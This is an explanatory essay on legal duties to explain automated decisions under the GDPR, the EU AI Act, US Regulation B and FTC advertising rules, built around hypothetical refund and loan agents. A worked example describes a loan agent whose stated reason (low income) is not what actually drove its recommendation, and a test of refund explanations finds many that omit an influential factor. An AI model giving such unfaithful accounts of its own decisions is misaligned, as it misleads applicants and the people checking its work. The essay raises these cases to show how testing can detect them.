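An employee who checks refusals can ask for whatever information helps her most, but a customer may have to rely on what the law entitles her to. The main legal duties to explain apply to certain decisions about people, such as refusing a loan. If a chatbot summarises a contract or suggests a recipe, nobody has to explain why it wrote what it did.

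Comparing the refund agent with a hypothetical loan agent at a bank helps show where these duties apply. The loan agent reads applications and bank statements, searches the bank's lending policy and recommends approval or refusal. A loan officer makes the final decision and nearly always follows the recommendation.

### The right to an explanation under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Someone affected by such a decision can usually contest it and have a human review it. Article 15(1)(h) also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The leading judgment on what that phrase means is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union.

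An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit standing too low. When she asked for the logic behind the assessment, Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score and said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". According to the Vienna court that referred the case, this information showed that her credit standing was very good. If so, the result Dun & Bradstreet explained couldn't have led to the refusal.

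The Court of Justice held that the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. The word "actually" comes close to requiring a faithful explanation. If the real assessment differed from the one she had received, the company had to explain how it reached the real one.

The Court held that neither a complex formula, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company therefore can't meet the duty by sending the customer a model's files or an agent's trace. It also can't refuse to explain on the grounds that the system is complicated. For profiling like this, the Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, which is the kind of information a counterfactual test produces.

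A customer may still be unable to check whether the explanation is true. An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted the company to disclose its formula, the value it had given her on each factor, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule over a year. The Court of Justice didn't adopt those disclosures as a minimum. If a company believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. National law can't exclude access whenever a trade secret is at stake. This is a sensible compromise, but a customer may need an official to find out that her explanation is false.

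### Would the refund refusal be covered?

The GDPR's examples of significant decisions are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human involvement. Refusing to take back working headphones after a voluntary 30-day limit probably doesn't have comparable effects. The customer would have a stronger case if the agent denied her a refund that the law guarantees, such as one for faulty goods.

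Even if she has no right to an explanation, she has a right to her personal data, including the delivery date and the note about her four earlier returns. She wouldn't learn from it whether the note influenced the refusal, but she would learn that the note exists. The shop also generally has to tell customers that they are dealing with an AI system. That duty comes from Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's law on AI systems, most of which has applied since 2 August 2026 according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

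If the GDPR's duty to explain did apply, the shop would have to tell her which of her data had been used and how, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). A trace could show which data the agent received, but not how it used them. The agent's self-explanation is short and clear, which is the right form, but the shop would have to test whether the 30-day limit was the principle "actually applied".

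The shop could avoid the problem by having ordinary code compare the delivery date with the limit. It could then truthfully tell the customer that 41 days had passed and that she would have received a refund if she had asked by day 30.

It is harder to tell whether the loan decision is "solely" automated when an officer signs it. The law firm Arthur Cox points to an earlier judgment, *SCHUFA*, in which the Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it. In that case, the company that produced the score was not the one that made the decision. Still, a bank whose officer nearly always follows its agent shouldn't assume that her signature takes the decision outside the GDPR.

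### What the AI Act adds, and when

The AI Act has two further provisions on explanation for systems it classes as high-risk. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses, which include assessing people's creditworthiness but not handling refunds, so the provisions probably cover the loan agent but not the refund agent.

Article 13 requires the company that supplies the system to design it so that the bank can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's accuracy and limitations and, where applicable, any features that help to explain its output. Article 13 does not give the rejected applicant a right to information.

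Article 86 does give her such a right against the bank. She can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The right covers decisions that a person takes based on a high-risk system's output, so it applies even though the officer signed the decision.

A trace would be good evidence of the system's role, for example that the agent read the bank statements and recommended refusal before the officer decided. It wouldn't be enough to explain the main elements of the decision, which presumably include the reasons for it. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively. That is a reasonable reading of "meaningful", although Article 86 doesn't state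 that requirement.

The right applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it. According to a commentary published by AlgoSoc, its practical impact is likely to be limited because it "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR. The right may mainly be useful for decisions in which a human plays a real part, since the GDPR's right to an explanation doesn't cover those.

In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of the high-risk rules. Article 13 will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, and to AI in certain regulated products from 2 August 2028. So the supplier of the loan agent doesn't have to comply with Article 13 in December 2026.

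Article 86's status is less clear. The Omnibus didn't postpone it, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the date Austria's social affairs ministry gave consumers in *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025). But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the EU did postpone the rule that makes Annex III systems high-risk. An applicant therefore probably can't rely on Article 86 yet, though a court might disagree.

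She may have to wait even longer if the bank's system is old. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market before the new date only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case. For now, the GDPR is the safer basis for her request.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

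US law is more precise about what a rejected loan applicant must receive. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must give the principal reasons for a refusal or tell the applicant that she can request them. The reasons must be specific, so it isn't enough to say that she failed to meet the lender's internal standards or reach a qualifying score.

The official commentary on Regulation B requires a lender's reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". It doesn't set a number of reasons, but states that more than four are unlikely to be helpful. The lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is acceptable. The applicant may therefore learn less than a European applicant about what would have changed the result.

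For traditional scoring systems, which add up points for each factor, the commentary accepts several ways of choosing the principal reasons. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who only just passed, or furthest below all applicants. Suppose the pass mark is 75 points and a rejected applicant has 45 (invented numbers):

| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
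|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 28 | 40 |
| Time in current job | 10 | 22 | 20 |
| Existing debt | 15 | 25 | 30 |
| Total | 45 | 75 | 90 |

Her largest shortfalls are in time in her job (12 points) and debt (10) when she is compared with applicants who just passed, and in income (20) and debt (15) when she is compared with all applicants. A lender that names two reasons could therefore give either pair, and both methods are acceptable. As with feature attribution, the result depends on the baseline. But all of these factors did lower her score, and anyone with the scoring table can verify that, whereas a language model that recommends a refusal has no such table.

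In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, told lenders that they can't use a model if its complexity prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. It also warned that methods for explaining a model afterwards only approximate it, so lenders have to be able to validate them. The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, but lenders' duty to give reasons doesn't depend on a circular. It comes from the statute and Regulation B, which have no exception for complex models.

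### Finding a lawful reason for the loan refusal

Suppose the bank's agent recommends refusing a loan and writes, "The applicant's income is too low." The trace shows that the agent received her income, her debts and several hundred payments from her bank statements, but not which of these were the principal reasons for the recommendation. The trace can still help the bank rule out a false reason, for instance if the agent cites information it never received.

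The agent's own explanation names a specific reason, so it could go straight into a letter. Before sending it, the bank should find out whether the reason is true. Say it runs three versions of the application 30 times each (invented numbers):

| Version of the application | Refusals recommended |
|---|---|
| Original | 27 of 30 |
| Income raised well above the bank's minimum | 26 of 30 |
| Payments to gambling sites removed | 6 of 30 |

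The gambling payments had a large effect on the recommendation and the income had almost none. A letter that gave only low income as the reason would mislead the applicant and would be hard to defend under either the GDPR or Regulation B. The letter could be accurate if the officer made her own assessment and refused because of the income, but not if she merely approved the agent's recommendation.

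These tests would give the bank evidence for a better reason, but it would need to run them for each refused applicant or show that the results carry over from similar cases. It would also have to test changes to several factors together. Low income and high debt could each be enough for a refusal, in which case changing only one would not reverse the decision.

A separate rule-based step is the most reliable option for this loan. The language model could extract the figures from the documents, and ordinary code could refuse any applicant whose income is below €2,000 a month or whose debt payments exceed 40% of income. If the applicant earns €1,700 a month and pays €765 (45%) towards her debts, the code can report that she failed both conditions. It can also calculate that she would have met both with an income of €2,000, because the same payments would then be about 38% of her income.

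This is the kind of readable decision model that Rudin recommends, and the reason given is accurate even when the language model makes a mistake. If it misread an income of €2,700 as €1,700, the letter would show that the bank had recorded €1,700, and the applicant could correct it. But the bank loses much of this advantage if the code relies on a judgment by the language model, such as "financial stability: poor".

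### What bank supervisors want explained

Financial supervisors also want banks to understand their models, mainly because a faulty model can cause large losses. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) review the supervisors' rules in *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks. Many existing guidelines on model risk don't mention explainability, but they imply it by requiring banks to document, validate and monitor their models and have them independently reviewed. Banks have difficulty meeting these requirements with complex AI models, especially those bought from another company.

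Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that supervisors may have to accept a trade-off between explainability and performance, and could allow a model that is hard to explain if it performs better and the bank manages the risks properly. Supervisors could limit models that calculate how much capital a bank must hold against losses to certain types of lending, or set a minimum for the capital requirement they produce.

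This makes sense for a bank's overall risk, which it can measure by comparing predictions with repayments on thousands of loans. But a bank could satisfy its supervisor that the loan agent is accurate and well controlled and still be unable to give the rejected applicant a specific and accurate reason.

### Advertising an AI that "explains its decisions"

A company that has no legal duty to explain an answer can still face legal action if it advertises that it does but cannot support the claim. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they make it. How much evidence they need depends on factors including the claim, the product, the harm if the claim is false, the cost of testing and what experts consider reasonable. An advertiser that implies a particular level of proof, for example by saying "tests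 show", must have at least that much. In the EU, courts and authorities can require a trader to prove factual claims made to consumers, and can treat a claim as inaccurate if the proof is missing or insufficient.

The FTC applied this rule in 2025 to Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC's complaint, independent testing found the tool only 53% accurate on general content. The FTC also alleged that the model was trained or fine-tuned to classify only academic text effectively. Workado settled, and the final order bars it from making claims about the effectiveness of such products without competent and reliable evidence. The case shows why a company can't advertise a result for all uses if it holds only for one kind of text.

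A seller of the refund agent might say "our AI explains its decisions" and mean only that every refusal includes a sentence with "because". Many customers would understand more than that, as the preliminary study by Kim and colleagues suggests. The seller should therefore assume that the advertisement promises the real reason and collect evidence for that before publishing it:

1. Draw a random sample of live decisions, including wrong ones, and save the full generation context of each.
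2. Run a counterfactual test on the factor that the explanation gives as the reason.
3. Do the same with factors that the explanation leaves out, such as the note about earlier returns.
4. Repeat the tests whenever the model or its instructions change.

Suppose the seller tests 400 refusals, and changing the stated factor makes approval much more likely in 340 of them (85%, with a 95% interval of about 81% to 88%). Suppose also that in 100 of the 400, changing a factor the explanation didn't mention makes approval much more likely. The unqualified slogan would be misleading, because a quarter of the explanations left out a factor that affected the chance of approval. Salesforce's promise to reveal "exactly" how agents decide would need even stronger evidence, because "exactly" implies that the explanation omits nothing.

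If ordinary code decides on refunds and the language model only writes the message, the seller can support a narrower claim with much less work. It could advertise that the agent "states the rule behind every refund decision", provided it has checked that the code makes every decision and that each message gives the correct rule. The safest way to get the rule right in the messages is to have the code insert it, along with the dates.
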